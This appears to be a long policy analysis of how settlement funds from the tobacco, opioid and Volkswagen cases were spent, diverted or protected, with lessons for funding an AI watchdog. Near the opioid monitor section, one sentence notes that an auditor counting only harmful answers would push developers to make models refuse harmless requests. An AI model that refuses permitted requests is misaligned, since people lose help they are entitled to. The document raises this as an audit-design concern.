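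## What happened to the tobacco money that went to the states?

Tobacco companies paid American states and territories about $208 billion between 1998 and 2025, over a hundred times what they paid the national foundation. The states spent very little of it on preventing smoking. The settlement let each state decide how to use its share, so this could happen without any interference from tobacco companies.

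### Why the states could spend it on anything

The settlement's payment clauses don't require states to spend any of the money on health. Its opening recitals promise "significant funding for the advancement of public health", but recitals only explain why the parties are signing. Under the full text, which the California Attorney General publishes, the companies may not support spending the money on purposes unrelated to tobacco or health, but the states accepted no such limit on themselves.

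Nobody else can hold the states to the recitals either. Under the model consent decree attached to the settlement, only the state and the companies covered by it can enforce its terms, so a health charity has no right to sue.

The states had a reasonable argument for spending the money freely. They had sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, which taxpayers had already paid, so a legislature could regard the payments as a refund. On that view, spending them on schools or roads isn't diversion. Anti-smoking groups reply that the states promised to spend a significant part of the money on addressing the harm that tobacco does, though the contract contains no such promise.

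### How the payments shrink

The original companies owe the states a payment every April, forever. Its base amount has been $9 billion a year since 2018, before several adjustments. An inflation adjustment raises it each year by 3% or the rise in consumer prices, whichever is greater. A volume adjustment lowers it if the companies shipped fewer than 475.656 billion cigarettes in the previous year:

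reduction = payment × 0.98 × (1 − cigarettes shipped ÷ 475.656 billion)

For example, NAAG (2026) lists shipments of 250.461 billion cigarettes in 2011, which is 52.7% of the base volume. Multiplying the 47.3% shortfall by 0.98 gives a reduction of 46.4%, which cut each $1 billion of the payment due in 2012 to $536 million. Thirteen years of inflation adjustments at the 3% minimum would raise that to about $787 million.

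The two adjustments roughly cancel out when shipments fall by 3% a year. When shipments fall by 10%, the payment falls by about 7%. Colorado's payment dropped by 7.2% to $77.0 million in 2025, after shipments fell by more than 10%. Colorado Legislative Council Staff expects it to fall to $65.2 million by 2028.

The settlement gives a state only a weak financial incentive to keep its own residents smoking, because each state gets a fixed share of a national payment that depends on national cigarette shipments. If a state with 2% of the country's smokers and a $100 million annual payment cut its smoking in half, national shipments would fall by 1% and the state would lose about $1 million a year. Smoking costs the United States over $241 billion a year in health care, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*, and government programs pay more than 60%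 of it. Discouraging prevention to protect settlement payments would therefore be a very bad deal for a state.

The states have a much stronger interest in the companies staying in business. If a large company went bankrupt, the states could lose its whole payment at once. In 2003 an Illinois judge told Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict about "light" cigarettes. The company warned that it might miss its next settlement payment, and attorneys general from many of the states that had sued it a few years earlier asked the court to reduce the bond.

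Two other clauses give the states an interest in the companies' success. If the original companies' profits from cigarettes rise above an inflation-adjusted benchmark, the states recover up to a quarter of the increase, as long as the volume adjustment has cost them at least that much. And if the signatories lose more than two percentage points of market share to companies outside the settlement, compared with 1997, the payment can fall by 3% for each point beyond two, so a seven-point loss can cost the states 15%.

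A state can escape this penalty by diligently enforcing a law that makes companies outside the settlement set money aside for future lawsuits. States thus protect their settlement money by policing the small competitors of the companies they sued. In 2013, arbitrators reviewing enforcement in 2003 found that nine states had been diligent and six had not, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' table of payments.

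An AI watchdog would face a similar problem if its income, or that of the government funding it, rose and fell with AI companies' sales.

### How little went to prevention

In fiscal year 2026, the states will collect $21.7 billion from settlement payments and tobacco taxes, and will spend $728.6 million of it (3.4%) on preventing smoking and helping people quit. That is 22% of the $3.3 billion the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends. Only Maine meets its recommended level, and 17 states spend less than a tenth of theirs. Tobacco companies spend over $8.6 billion a year on marketing, nearly twelve times as much as the states spend on prevention.

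These figures come from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and its partners, including the Truth Initiative. They all want more money for such programs, but they measure the states against the CDC's benchmark rather than one of their own.

The 3.4% figure is slightly unfair to the states, because most of the $21.7 billion is tax revenue, not settlement money. Settlement payments were about $7.3 billion in 2025, including unusually large sums for Massachusetts and Washington. Prevention spending equals about a tenth of these payments. The states could fully meet the CDC's recommendation with roughly half of their settlement money.

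States probably would have spent something on prevention without a settlement, so even the tenth overstates what the settlement added. The national totals don't separate new spending from money that replaced older spending. Lawyers who negotiated the opioid settlements two decades later knew this record and wrote rules on how governments could spend the opioid money.

### Selling the future payments

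Many state and local governments set up shell corporations that sold bonds to investors and promised to repay them from future settlement payments. The governments received cash immediately, and the investors took the risk that people would smoke less than expected. The Star's *Default shakes a US$80bil corner of Muni Market* (2026), a Bloomberg report, explains that investors received high yields in return.

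Suppose a county expects $10 million a year for 30 years, or $300 million in total. Investors who want a 7% return will pay about $124 million for those payments today. Only part of the $176 million difference is a loss, because a dollar in 30 years is worth much less than a dollar now. But if the county could otherwise have borrowed at 4%, the same payments would have repaid a loan of about $173 million. The county has given up about $49 million in today's money to make someone else bear the risk.

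Truthout's *Investors Haul in Nearly Half the Tobacco Settlement Cash*, a republished ProPublica investigation, reports that nearly half of the payments were going to bondholders. Supporters of the bond sales replied that governments got money for projects right away and were protected if a cigarette maker failed.

The supporters' argument looks better now than it did then. Cigarette sales have fallen much faster than investors expected, and in June 2026 the corporation that issued bonds for Nassau County, New York, became the first to default. Tobacco Reporter found that the corporation received only $14.7 million in April but owed $35.9 million in principal and $8.3 million in interest on June 1. Investors will probably get their interest, and eventually their principal, because the tobacco companies' payments never end. But they bear the cost of the delay, while the county has had its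 cash for years.

Selling future settlement payments, even at a fair price, is bad for a program that needs money every year. The officials who arrange the sale can spend decades of income during their own terms, and later payments go to bondholders instead of their successors. A settlement meant to support a watchdog for decades should therefore forbid selling its future payments or borrowing against them.

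### Mississippi's court order

Mississippi, Minnesota and Oklahoma each tried to put some of their money beyond the legislature's reach. Their payments and current spending on prevention, from the table by Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, look like this:

| | Received, 1998–2025 | Received in 2025 | State spending on prevention, financial year 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | $3,754 million | $108.4 million | $8.7 million |
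| Minnesota | $5,630 million | $152.9 million | $12.2 million |
| Oklahoma | $1,946 million | $58.9 million | $36.4 million |

Mississippi and Minnesota each spend the equivalent of 8% of their yearly payment on prevention, and Oklahoma spends 62%.

Mississippi settled separately in 1997, before the national agreement. Its attorney general, Mike Moore, helped create the Partnership for a Healthy Mississippi, a nonprofit that ran programs against youth smoking. In December 2000 the court that handled the state's lawsuit ordered that $20 million of the settlement money go to the Partnership every year. The order bypassed the legislature, which normally decides how the state spends its money.

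The arrangement lasted until Governor Haley Barbour challenged it. Barbour, who took office in 2004, had been a Washington lobbyist whose firm represented tobacco companies. His side argued that the money belonged to the state and that only the legislature could spend it. The court agreed and cancelled its own order in 2006. The Mississippi Supreme Court upheld that decision the next year, and the Partnership lost its main source of income. The legislature then set up a program in the state health department, but the $8.7 million Mississippi now spends is less than half what the Partnership used to receive, even before adjusting for inflation.

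Barbour's past work for tobacco clients is not enough to show capture. Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that the industry's own actions caused the change. A governor with no ties to tobacco could have made the same argument, and the courts accepted it on its merits. The tobacco companies also saved nothing on their payments, because they owed Mississippi the same amount whoever spent it.

The Partnership's weakness was that its money belonged to the state first. The national foundation didn't have this problem, since the settlement named it as a recipient and the companies' payments to it never became state revenue.

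### Minnesota's fund with a fixed life

Minnesota also settled separately, in 1998. The court set aside $202 million of the settlement for a new nonprofit, the Minnesota Partnership for Action Against Tobacco, later called ClearWay Minnesota. It was to spend 25 years helping people quit smoking and funding research, then close. Its money was separate from the state budget, and the court supervised its spending.

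The legislature created its own endowment for tobacco prevention with other settlement money. In 2003 it emptied that endowment to help close a large state deficit, while ClearWay kept its money. Both funds came from the same settlement and faced the same budget crisis, so the comparison is unusually direct. Legislators could pass another law to spend the endowment they had created, but they couldn't spend money that a court had given to a separate organization.

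ClearWay was still accountable to a court. In the early 2000s the state's attorney general, Mike Hatch, complained to the court that ClearWay was spending too much on campaigns for smoking bans and too little on helping individual smokers. The judge told it to do more for people who wanted to quit. This was outside control over the choice of subjects, one of the five controls, but it was exercised by a judge applying the fund's original purpose, not by a politician who wanted the money.

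ClearWay could also spend more each year because it had a fixed lifespan. If it had received the full $202 million at the start and earned 5% a year, it could have spent about $14.3 million a year for 25 years. A permanent endowment of the same size would have provided about $8.1 million a year at a 4% spending rate.

The drawback is that people were still smoking when ClearWay closed. To prepare for this, it had handed its quit-smoking services to the state health department in 2020. Those services now depend on the legislature, which had emptied the earlier endowment. A planned end suits a task that will be finished by a known date, but auditing AI companies probably won't be, because they will keep releasing new models.

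### Oklahoma's constitutional trust

In 2000, Oklahoma voters amended the state constitution to create the Tobacco Settlement Endowment Trust, or TSET, which invests its share of the payments and spends only the earnings. According to the Oklahoma Supreme Court's *Tobacco Settlement Endowment Trust Fund v. Stitt*, the state's leaders put the trust in the constitution explicitly to keep the legislature from diverting the money. The state's attorney general at the time said no other state had done the same.

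The amendment also makes it hard for one politician to control the board of directors, which awards the grants. Seven officials, including the governor, the leaders of both legislative chambers and the attorney general, each appoint one director. No more than four directors may belong to the same party, and every congressional district must have at least one. Directors serve seven-year terms that end in different years, so a new governor can't replace the board.

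By June 2024 the trust held $1.858 billion, almost the total Oklahoma had received from the tobacco companies. Its budget that year allocated $77.7 million, about 4.2% of the fund, to programs on tobacco and on the health of children and older people. In January 2025, Oklahoma funded tobacco prevention at 89.8% of the CDC's recommended level, third among the states in Axios' *Anti-smoking spending by state, mapped* (2025).

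A fund this large attracts politicians. In 2020 the legislature asked voters to cut the trust's share of each settlement payment from 75% to 25% and use the difference for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. About 59% voted no. The constitution required voters' approval for the change, whereas Minnesota's legislators could empty their endowment through an ordinary budget.

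In 2025 Oklahoma's legislature tried to change the board without asking the voters. Under House Bill 2783, directors would "serve at the pleasure of their appointing authority" for up to seven years. The bill became law without the governor's signature (Public Radio Tulsa, *Controversial Oklahoma TSET law unconstitutional, high court rules*, 2026). It didn't affect the money itself, but an official could have dismissed a director over a single grant, which would have given every director a reason to please the official who could fire them.

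TSET challenged the law in the state's supreme court on July 1, 2025, eight weeks before it was due to take effect. The court suspended the law in August and struck it down by eight votes to one on January 13, 2026.

The state's lawyers argued that the legislature could set rules for removing directors because the constitution has no rules on it, and because the legislature may pass laws to "further implement" the trust. The judges replied that a law implementing a constitutional rule can't contradict it, and that this bill "doesn't clarify TSET, it subverts it". The constitution requires seven-year terms, and the judges relied on a 1913 case that treated an official who can be dismissed at any time as having no term. They also noted that nobody had identified a problem with the fixed terms that the bill would solve.

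Justice Jett dissented alone, without defending the law. Jett thought that the case should have started in a lower court, and that TSET had not shown it would suffer any harm, since there was no evidence that anyone was about to remove a director. The majority answered that TSET didn't have to wait for a dismissal before challenging the law.

The ruling leaves two ways to change the board. The judges suggested that a law allowing removal for a serious cause, such as a disability that prevents a director from working, might be acceptable. Voters can also amend the constitution.

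### The dispute over TSET's investments

One board awards TSET's grants, and a separate board, chaired by the elected state treasurer, Todd Russ, manages its investments. The investment board has adopted a policy of considering "Oklahoma values" when it chooses investments and hires asset managers, according to Southwest Ledger's *TSET Investment Board Adopts Anti-ESG Policies Backed by State Treasurer*. The policy also opposes ESG investing, which takes environmental, social and governance issues into account. One member, John Waldo, voted against the policy. *TSET investment policy on Oklahoma values draws legal questions* (Monies, 2026) reports that a board member warned the policy could get the board into legal trouble.

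The choice of advisers is controversial too. KGOU's *TSET investment consultant partnered with Russ allies during bid process* (2026) reports that the trust, despite record returns, replaced its longtime investment consultant with a firm that had partnered with close allies of Russ while bidding for the work.

The Oklahoma attorney general concluded in *A.G. Opinion 2026-7* (2026) that state law requires the TSET Board of Investors to follow the prudent investor rule, under which trustees must invest carefully for the benefit of the trust. The board has also fired the attorney general as its legal counsel and accused the office of obstructing $200 million of investments that the board had approved. Russ called the alleged obstruction a threat to the board's constitutional independence, and both he and his critics say they are protecting the fund from politics.

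The money stays in the trust, so this isn't diversion, but it could still reduce what the trust can do. If political tests lowered the return on $2 billion by half a percentage point, TSET would lose $10 million a year, about an eighth of its 2024 program budget. There is no public evidence yet that they have lowered returns. But an endowed watchdog needs to protect the people who invest its money as carefully as the people who spend it, and Oklahoma's constitution protected the directors much better than the investment board.

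## Did the opioid settlements keep their money on its purpose?

The opioid settlements came with spending rules that the tobacco settlement lacked, and the rules seem to have helped. Governments have put much of the opioid money into treating addiction and preventing overdoses. But nobody can trace about a fifth of it through public records, and the rules barely discourage governments from using it to replace money they were already spending.

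### Rules written after the tobacco settlement

Companies accused of recklessly marketing and distributing opioid painkillers are paying roughly $58 billion to settle lawsuits, according to KFF Health News' *Leadership Vacuum*. Nearly half of this goes to local governments. The official website, National Opioid Settlement, lists up to $4.90 billion from CVS and up to $5.52 billion from Walgreens. Under another agreement, the three largest American drug distributors, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora), are paying over 18 years.

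The full text of the distributors' agreement is attached to Wayne County Circuit Court's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal of Settling Distributors with Prejudice* (2022), the order that approved it for Michigan. It has four main protections:

1. Governments must spend at least 85% of the maximum payments on "opioid remediation", which means treating addiction, preventing overdoses and otherwise reducing the harm opioids do. The 85% applies to the whole 18 years, not to any single year.
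2. Unless a state arranges something else, 15% goes to the state, 15% to its local governments, and 70% to a fund that can pay only for future remediation. States that write their own plans must also reserve at least 70% for future remediation.
3. An appendix called Exhibit E lists approved uses. The *List of Opioid Remediation Uses* (2022) gives priority to a few of them, such as naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, and addiction medication for people without insurance.
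4. A state without its own plan must appoint an advisory committee with at least as many local as state representatives. The committee recommends how to spend the 70%, and state agencies must consider its advice but don't have to follow it.

The list of uses in Exhibit E is not exhaustive, and the settlements let governments reimburse themselves for past programs of the same kind, according to the Michigan Association of Counties' *Opioid Settlement Requirements Spending Reporting* (2025). A county can therefore pay itself back for a treatment program it ran years ago and spend that money on anything. California Healthline describes paying old bills with settlement money as perhaps the most contentious use, even where it is legal.

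### What the agreements leave out

The settlements have no formal penalties for misuse, no way to recover misspent money and no reporting requirements, according to Reason's *How Opioid Settlement Money Turned Into a $600K Party Fund*. This is nearly right, but the distributors' agreement contains a narrow reporting duty and a tiny penalty.

A government that spends settlement money on something other than remediation must report the amount and the use to the fund's administrator and the companies, and the parties intended these reports to be public. But governments report these exceptions themselves, so a town that calls a concert "remediation" doesn't have to report it under this clause.

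It is up to the companies to seek a penalty. If they believe a state has missed the 85% target, they can ask to discuss it and then seek to cut the state's later payments by at most 5% of the shortfall. They can't cut payments reserved for future remediation. For example, if a state is due $1 billion, it has to spend $850 million on remediation. If it spends only $650 million, the companies could cut its later payments by at most $10 million, leaving the state $190 million ahead. The state could also fall behind for years and promise to catch up before the eighteenth year.

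The companies have little to gain from checking how the settlement money is spent, and legal experts doubt that they check, according to KFF Health News' *Who's Policing Opioid Settlement Spending?* States and their local governments can sometimes sue each other over misuse. Charities and bereaved families can't enforce the agreement, as health charities couldn't enforce the tobacco settlement.

That leaves the state attorneys general, who won the money. In 2025 two advocacy groups surveyed their offices in 56 states and territories, and only three mentioned a way to report misuse of opioid money. Only Oklahoma had a dedicated form, which it created in response to the survey. It had received one complaint, which proved to be without merit. The groups have since set up a public database of alleged misuse, which started with about 150 examples.

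### Where the money went in 2024

The best national figures come from a database that KFF Health News compiled with researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Shatterproof, an addiction nonprofit. They filed public records requests, searched government websites and sorted more than 10,500 entries into categories. KFF Health News' *From Narcan to Gun Silencers, Opioid Settlement Cash Pays Law Enforcement Tabs* reports that states and localities spent or committed nearly $2.7 billion in 2024. About $615 million went to treatment, $279 million to overdose reversal drugs and training, and $227 million to housing programs for people with addictions.

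Those three categories make up about 42% of the total. By comparison, states' spending on tobacco prevention equals about a tenth of their tobacco payments. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because opioid remediation includes treatment and housing as well as prevention, but the gap is still large.

The database is limited because some places publish no reports or don't separate their spending by year. The researchers also changed their methods, so readers can't compare 2024 with the year before. The Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association's *Opioid Litigation Proceeds* (2025) reports that, in general, it is fairly easy to track what governments receive but much harder to find out exactly how they spend it.

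Law enforcement gets the most press attention, but it received only about $61 million in 2024, a little over 2% of the total. Some of this paid for work that public health experts largely support, such as social workers accompanying police on overdose calls. Other purchases are harder to defend, such as the more than $67,000 that Oak Hill, West Virginia, spent on a drone and surveillance cameras for its police. Its city manager said small local governments aren't set up to run a grant system for treatment centers, which is a reasonable concern about sending them so much of the money. Studies have found that drug busts can make the overdose crisis worse, while giving police overdose reversal drugs saves lives.

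A state's spending can also differ greatly from the national average. Reason reports that in West Virginia, more than half of one year's spending went to police vehicles, jail bills and salaries, and only 6% to treatment and recovery.

### Misuse, supplanting and unpopular purchases

Critics of opioid settlement spending often use "misuse" for three different problems. The first is misuse in the strict sense, where a government breaks the rules on spending the money. The second is supplanting, where a government spends the money on an approved purpose but cuts its own spending on that purpose. The third is spending that is legal but that many people consider a waste.

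Irvington, New Jersey, clearly misused its settlement money if the state comptroller's findings are right. The township received a little over $1 million and spent more than $630,000 of it on two summer concerts that it called "Opioid Awareness Day". Investigators found almost no health programming beyond pamphlets printed from the internet and a small table with a little naloxone. Two large posters of the mayor stood beside the stage. About $370,000 went to businesses owned by the immediate family of a township employee who performed as a DJ. New Jersey's rules require "evidence-based" or "evidence-informed" spending, so the comptroller had a standard to apply.

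Florida is a less certain case. Governor Ron DeSantis' office directed more than $4 million of opioid money to ads against a 2024 ballot measure to legalize marijuana, according to WUSF's *State opioid council wasn't told settlement money was spent on anti-pot*, which summarizes Orlando Sentinel reporting. Marijuana isn't an opioid, and the ads served a political campaign. But the national rules allow some spending on other purposes, so this spending alone would not breach the 85% target. Nobody told the state's opioid council about the ads, and its members said their questions about them had gone unanswered for more than a year.

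Supplanting can involve far more money and is much harder to see. Imagine a county that spends $1 million a year of its own money on addiction treatment and receives $400,000 from the settlements. It spends all $400,000 on treatment and cuts its own contribution to $600,000. Its report shows that every settlement dollar went to treatment, yet patients get no more treatment than before. The KFF database would count the $400,000 as treatment spending, so the $615 million in that category may include a lot of money that didn't increase treatment. To detect this, someone would have to estimate what the county would have spent without the settlement.

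Supplanting, or using settlement money to replace existing funding, is legal in most places. Mantua Township, New Jersey, used about $79,000 to offset police wages and plans to do so every year. Los Angeles County put $1 million toward firefighters' pay, arguing that the opioid crisis heavily burdens emergency services. New Jersey's legislators gave health systems $45 million to help them absorb expected Medicaid cuts, over the objections of the state's attorney general and its opioid advisory council.

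Washington, D.C., law requires opioid money to "supplement, and not supplant" other funds. HealthDay (2026) reports that the city's 2027 budget nonetheless uses about $2.3 million of opioid money for its regular Medicaid contribution and at least $5.5 million for treatment centers that the general budget used to fund. The chair of the city's opioid commission objected that the city would have had to pay for these things anyway.

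In July 2026 the attorney general and the council member who chairs the health committee asked the health department to explain why the Medicaid payment was legal. The department replied publicly that the council had approved its budget and that the money supports efforts against addiction. The money may support those efforts, but that doesn't rule out supplanting existing funding. The council's approval shows why a ban on supplanting is hard to enforce against a legislature, which can approve a budget that breaks the legislature's own rule.

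The dispute over the largest sums is in Arizona, where the governor and legislature gave $115 million of opioid money to the state prison system in 2024. Attorney General Kris Mayes sued to stop the transfer, but the judge found no evidence that the prisons were breaking the agreement, and held that the agreement gave her no veto over the state budget. The Arizona Daily Star reports that a later state audit found the prisons had spent $50.9 million without records showing that it went to approved purposes. Budget proposals from both the governor and Republican legislators would nevertheless take another $40 million.

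The governor's office says the prisons spend the money on treating hepatitis C, an approved use. Mayes' office agrees that this use can qualify, but only if the infection came from opioid use, and nobody documented whether it did. It also objects that the state already had a duty to treat its prisoners. So the $50.9 million may be misuse, supplanting of money the state already had to spend, or both, and nobody can work out the amounts without records.

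The auditor warned that Arizona could forfeit more than $1 billion in future payments, but this looks unlikely, at least under the distributors' agreement. Even if the state never made up the $50.9 million and all of it counted toward a shortfall, the distributors could recover only about $2.5 million.

### New York's three overseers

New York has plenty of power to oversee its opioid money but makes little use of it. Local governments directly control about 46% of the money. The Office of Addiction Services and Supports can audit the programs it pays for and withhold future money from local governments that break certain requirements. The office told KFF Health News that it had never withheld any. In February 2025, its commissioner told the state's advisory board that the office had "no oversight" over the local share.

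The attorney general, Letitia James, won the settlements, but her office said that it would concentrate on the companies and that its partners in state and local government oversee the money. The state comptroller can audit public bodies, but began to examine this money only years after the payments started.

Outsiders did much of the checking. The Legal Action Center, an advocacy group, requested records from New York City and 56 counties. It found $150,000 that Cortland County had labeled only "Sheriff Jail". Sullivan County had spent more than $67,000 on Tasers and technology for extracting data from phones. The purchase was probably legal because the county used unrestricted money. Nassau County moved nearly $14 million of interest on unspent opioid money into its general budget, then returned it after a public outcry.

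New York has started to improve. Local governments must now publish what they spend, and the addiction office is auditing 19 of them. But that audit covers reporting and recordkeeping, and may not examine whether the purchases were appropriate. The office also doesn't check whether the published reports are accurate. The comptroller is now auditing the addiction office's oversight. Each agency could truthfully say that another also had the power to act. In Michigan and Kansas, the attorneys general have simply issued lists of things that governments may not buy.

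### Councils, foundations and public reports

The advisory councils in Florida, New Jersey and Washington, D.C., could all object, but officials could ignore them or not tell them what was happening. An informed council is still useful because its objections give reporters and legislators something to act on.

Ohio instead lets a private nonprofit, the OneOhio Recovery Foundation, decide how to spend 55% of the money. The foundation's board consists mostly of regional representatives. The state wrote this plan, the OneOhio memorandum, into its settlement with the distributors (National Opioid Settlement, 2021). The arrangement makes it harder for legislators to use the money to fill a budget gap. But the foundation argued that, as a private body, it didn't have to follow the public records law. An advocacy group, Harm Reduction Ohio, sued, and in 2023 the Ohio Supreme Court ruled that the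 foundation was in effect a public office and had to release its records. Legislators soon weakened the ruling through a provision in the state budget.

The OneOhio case shows a risk of making a watchdog private to protect it. The foundation needed independence from the legislature to keep its money, but that independence also gave it an argument for keeping its records secret. A private watchdog's founding document can settle the question by requiring the watchdog to follow public records rules.

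Oklahoma used part of its $270 million settlement in 2019 with Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, to endow an addiction research center at Oklahoma State University. Purdue paid $102.5 million for the center, and Purdue's owners, the Sackler family, promised another $75 million. The settlement named the center as a recipient, as the tobacco settlement did with its national foundation, so the money didn't have to pass through the legislature. Early payment also mattered, because Purdue filed for bankruptcy six months later and other states waited years to be paid.

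The arrangement annoyed Oklahoma's legislators, who had no say in it, and they passed a law sending later settlement money to the state treasury. The federal government also asked for part of the $270 million to recover its health care costs, though Truthout's *Biden Admin Vowed to Pursue Accountability for Opioid Crisis* reports that Oklahoma kept it all and later paid $390,000 from a separate settlement. The center studies and treats addiction rather than investigating drug companies, so its survival is better evidence of how to protect an endowment than of how to stay independent of a funder.

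North Carolina relied on public reporting to keep its opioid money on purpose. It sends 85% of the money to local governments, which must approve specific uses before they spend it and report on those uses every year. A public website shows the results for each county, so residents can see what their county bought, which in New York took a records request. Public reports make misuse easier to find, but someone still needs the power to stop it. The attorney general's office says it has no power to withhold the money, and in 2025 state legislators considered using some of it to fill budget gaps.

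### A database to catch suspicious orders

The agreement also requires a clearinghouse, a shared database that combines the three distributors' records. During the opioid crisis, a pharmacy buying suspicious quantities of pills could divide its orders among several distributors, each of which saw only its own sales. State officials can search the database without limit, while each company can see its rivals' sales but not which rival made them.

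*Injunctive Relief* (2022), the part of the agreement that contains these rules, requires the companies to pay $7.5 million a year for two years and $3 million a year for the next eight, or $39 million in total. An outside contractor runs the database, and the companies and the states each choose half of the panel that oversees it. The panel may plan for the clearinghouse to take over deciding how much each pharmacy can buy, but any distributor can opt out of that stage.

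The project started on time, and the Clearinghouse Advisory Panel published its invitation to contractors, *Controlled Substance Data Clearinghouse*, in May 2022. Under the agreement's timetable, the first systems should then have been ready by around the end of 2023. But according to Cencora's *Helping combat the opioid epidemic*, the company was still working with a contractor to implement the clearinghouse in its 2025 financial year, which began in October 2024. An undated McKesson page still describes the benefits in the future tense. It is hard to find public evidence that the clearinghouse is running, although states may have access that they haven't announced.

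The delay may have innocent causes, since combining private medical and commercial data is difficult. But half the overseers represent companies that have no commercial reason to hurry, and the agreement's funding clauses set no fine for a late start.

### The distributors' monitor

The companies also pay for a monitor who checks whether they follow the new rules, much as Volkswagen had to after its emissions scandal. The states and companies chose Michael Bresnick, a former federal prosecutor who had monitored Deutsche Bank, according to Venable's *Michael Bresnick Named Independent Compliance Monitor Under National Opioid Settlement* (2023), an announcement by his law firm. The agreement divides the five controls like this:

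| Control | What the agreement provides |
|---|---|
| Budget | The companies together pay up to $3 million a year, which arbitrators can raise to $5 million. The companies can challenge costs as excessive. |
| Leadership | Each side proposes three candidates and can veto any of them. The states choose from those left. If the two sides disagree about a dismissal, arbitrators decide, and only for good cause. |
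| Subjects | The agreement fixes eleven kinds of yearly review. The monitor picks which customer files to examine. |
| Access | The monitor can request documents and interviews, and report obstruction to the states. The companies can redact legally privileged material. |
| Publication | The company can comment on a draft for 30 days. The final report goes to the company and a committee of states, with no duty to publish it. |

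The rules on leadership are strong. The companies pay, but they can't choose the monitor on their own or fire one who writes a harsh report. This is much better than letting each company hire its own auditor.

Other terms help the companies. When the monitor contacts the states about a company's compliance, it should normally include the company's own officer or lawyer. Following the rules in good faith also creates a legal presumption that a company is acting reasonably, so a favorable report could help the company in court. The monitor's term lasts five years, while most of the conduct rules last ten. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, nobody will monitor compliance for roughly the last four years.

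Outsiders can't tell whether the monitor has been strict, because neither Bresnick nor the states appear to have published a yearly report. The formula for audit quality includes the chance that a problem gets reported. That chance may be high for reports to the states, but it is close to zero for reports to the public. This monitor's independence is therefore unknown if the test is whether it publishes damaging findings.

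The available evidence about the rules themselves comes from pharmacists and their regulators, and it suggests that the rules can restrict access to treatment, a problem the drafters worried about less. The agreement makes distributors limit how much of each type of controlled drug a pharmacy can buy, including buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction. *Report of the Task Force to Review Increasing Access to Medications* (2025), written for the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy, says that these limits are often too low and that pharmacies generally don't know what theirs are. Distributors sometimes reject orders without explanation. Some pharmacies have responded by turning away patients who pay cash or live far away, because both can look suspicious.

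Many pharmacists blame the Drug Enforcement Administration for these limits, but the DEA (2026) told the association in a letter that they come from the settlement, not from federal rules. The task force wrote that people had come to see the distributors as a "pseudo-regulatory agency", and complained that pharmacy boards have no authority to enforce the agreement. It gave no count of refused orders, so the size of the problem is unclear. But lapses in addiction treatment can be fatal, so even a modest number of refusals matters.

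The monitor's reviews are poorly designed to catch wrongly refused orders. The monitor samples pharmacies' requests for higher thresholds, but only for drugs on a list of those most often diverted to illegal use. The original list includes oxycodone and fentanyl but not buprenorphine. Another review covers orders that a company shipped despite a threshold, but none specifically covers orders it wrongly refused. Companies can therefore reduce their risk of a bad report by refusing too many orders. An AI auditor who counted only harmful answers would give developers a similar reason to make their models refuse harmless requests.

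A monitor's reports can be public, as they are for Mallinckrodt, an opioid maker that went bankrupt. The twelfth report, posted by Mallinckrodt (2025), covers the company's bans on promoting opioids and on funding third parties, and its duty to give the public access to company documents. According to the thirteenth, the monitor no longer files the reports in court, so readers now rely on the company to keep them on its website (Mallinckrodt, 2025).

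The public can also read many of the industry's internal papers in the Opioid Industry Documents Archive, run by Johns Hopkins and the University of California, San Francisco. Christine Minhee, a lawyer who tracks the settlements independently, sits on the archive's advisory committee. Researchers can use the archive to study what the companies did before the lawsuits, but they would need the monitor's reports to learn how the distributors behave now.

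## What happened when Volkswagen was left to spend part of its own settlement?

From 2009, Volkswagen and its Audi and Porsche brands sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected federal emissions tests. Volkswagen later admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third Partial Consent Decree* (2017) that the software disabled some of the pollution controls on the road. The cars then emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, according to PBS's *Facing charges, Volkswagen agrees to pay $4.3 billion*. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice (employees had destroyed documents) and importing the cars using false statements. It agreed to pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and a civil penalty of $1.45 billion.

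Volkswagen also had to fund three bodies, and its control over them varied widely. Its subsidiary Electrify America invests $2 billion in electric vehicles, mostly in public chargers. A trust of about $2.7 billion pays to replace old, dirty engines. A compliance monitor examined the company for three years. All three arose from the same company's offense, so their rules are easier to compare than those of a tobacco fund and an air pollution institute. But only the monitor was a watchdog, and the other two bodies do different jobs from each other.

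| | Electrify America | Mitigation trust | Compliance monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the leaders? | Volkswagen | The court appointed the trustee | The Justice Department, from Volkswagen's candidates |
| Who decided how to spend the money? | Volkswagen, subject to approval | States and tribes, within a list of allowed projects | Volkswagen and the monitor agreed on the fee |
| What could the government refuse? | California could refuse any part of a plan. The EPA could refuse plans that broke the rules. | Projects outside the list | Any candidate |
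| What was public? | Plans and yearly reports, without business secrets | In California, the spending plan and yearly reports | Yearly audits, but not the monitor's separate reports |
| Who keeps what the money bought? | Volkswagen | The owners of the new vehicles and equipment | Nobody, since the job ended after three years |

### A penalty that Volkswagen could invest

The rules for Volkswagen's $2 billion zero-emission vehicle (ZEV) investment are in *The ZEV Investment Commitment* (2016), an appendix to the first consent decree in the case. Volkswagen has to invest $800 million in California and $1.2 billion in the rest of the country over ten years, in four 30-month cycles, each with a new plan. It set up Electrify America in 2017 and put Mark McNabb, a former Volkswagen executive, in charge. Ferris (2019) reports in *How Volkswagen turned from diesel pariah into electric gorilla* that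 another Volkswagen executive abruptly replaced McNabb in 2018.

A company that pays a fine loses the money, but Volkswagen owns the network it builds and can charge drivers to use it. The network may also help the company sell cars. In late 2018, Volkswagen announced plans to spend $38 billion worldwide on electric drivetrains over the next four years.

The decree has some protections against self-dealing. The chargers must work with other companies' cars, the public education campaigns can't favor Volkswagen, and chargers at its dealerships don't count toward the $2 billion.

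Before the judge approved the deal, critics wanted much more outside control. In *EV leaders, politicians sound alarm bells over settlement*, von Kaenel (2016) quotes the head of ChargePoint, a competing charging company, who complained that Volkswagen was getting long-term control over American charging "as a reward for their misconduct". Several California legislators asked for an independent body to oversee the money but didn't get one.

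### Two regulators with different powers

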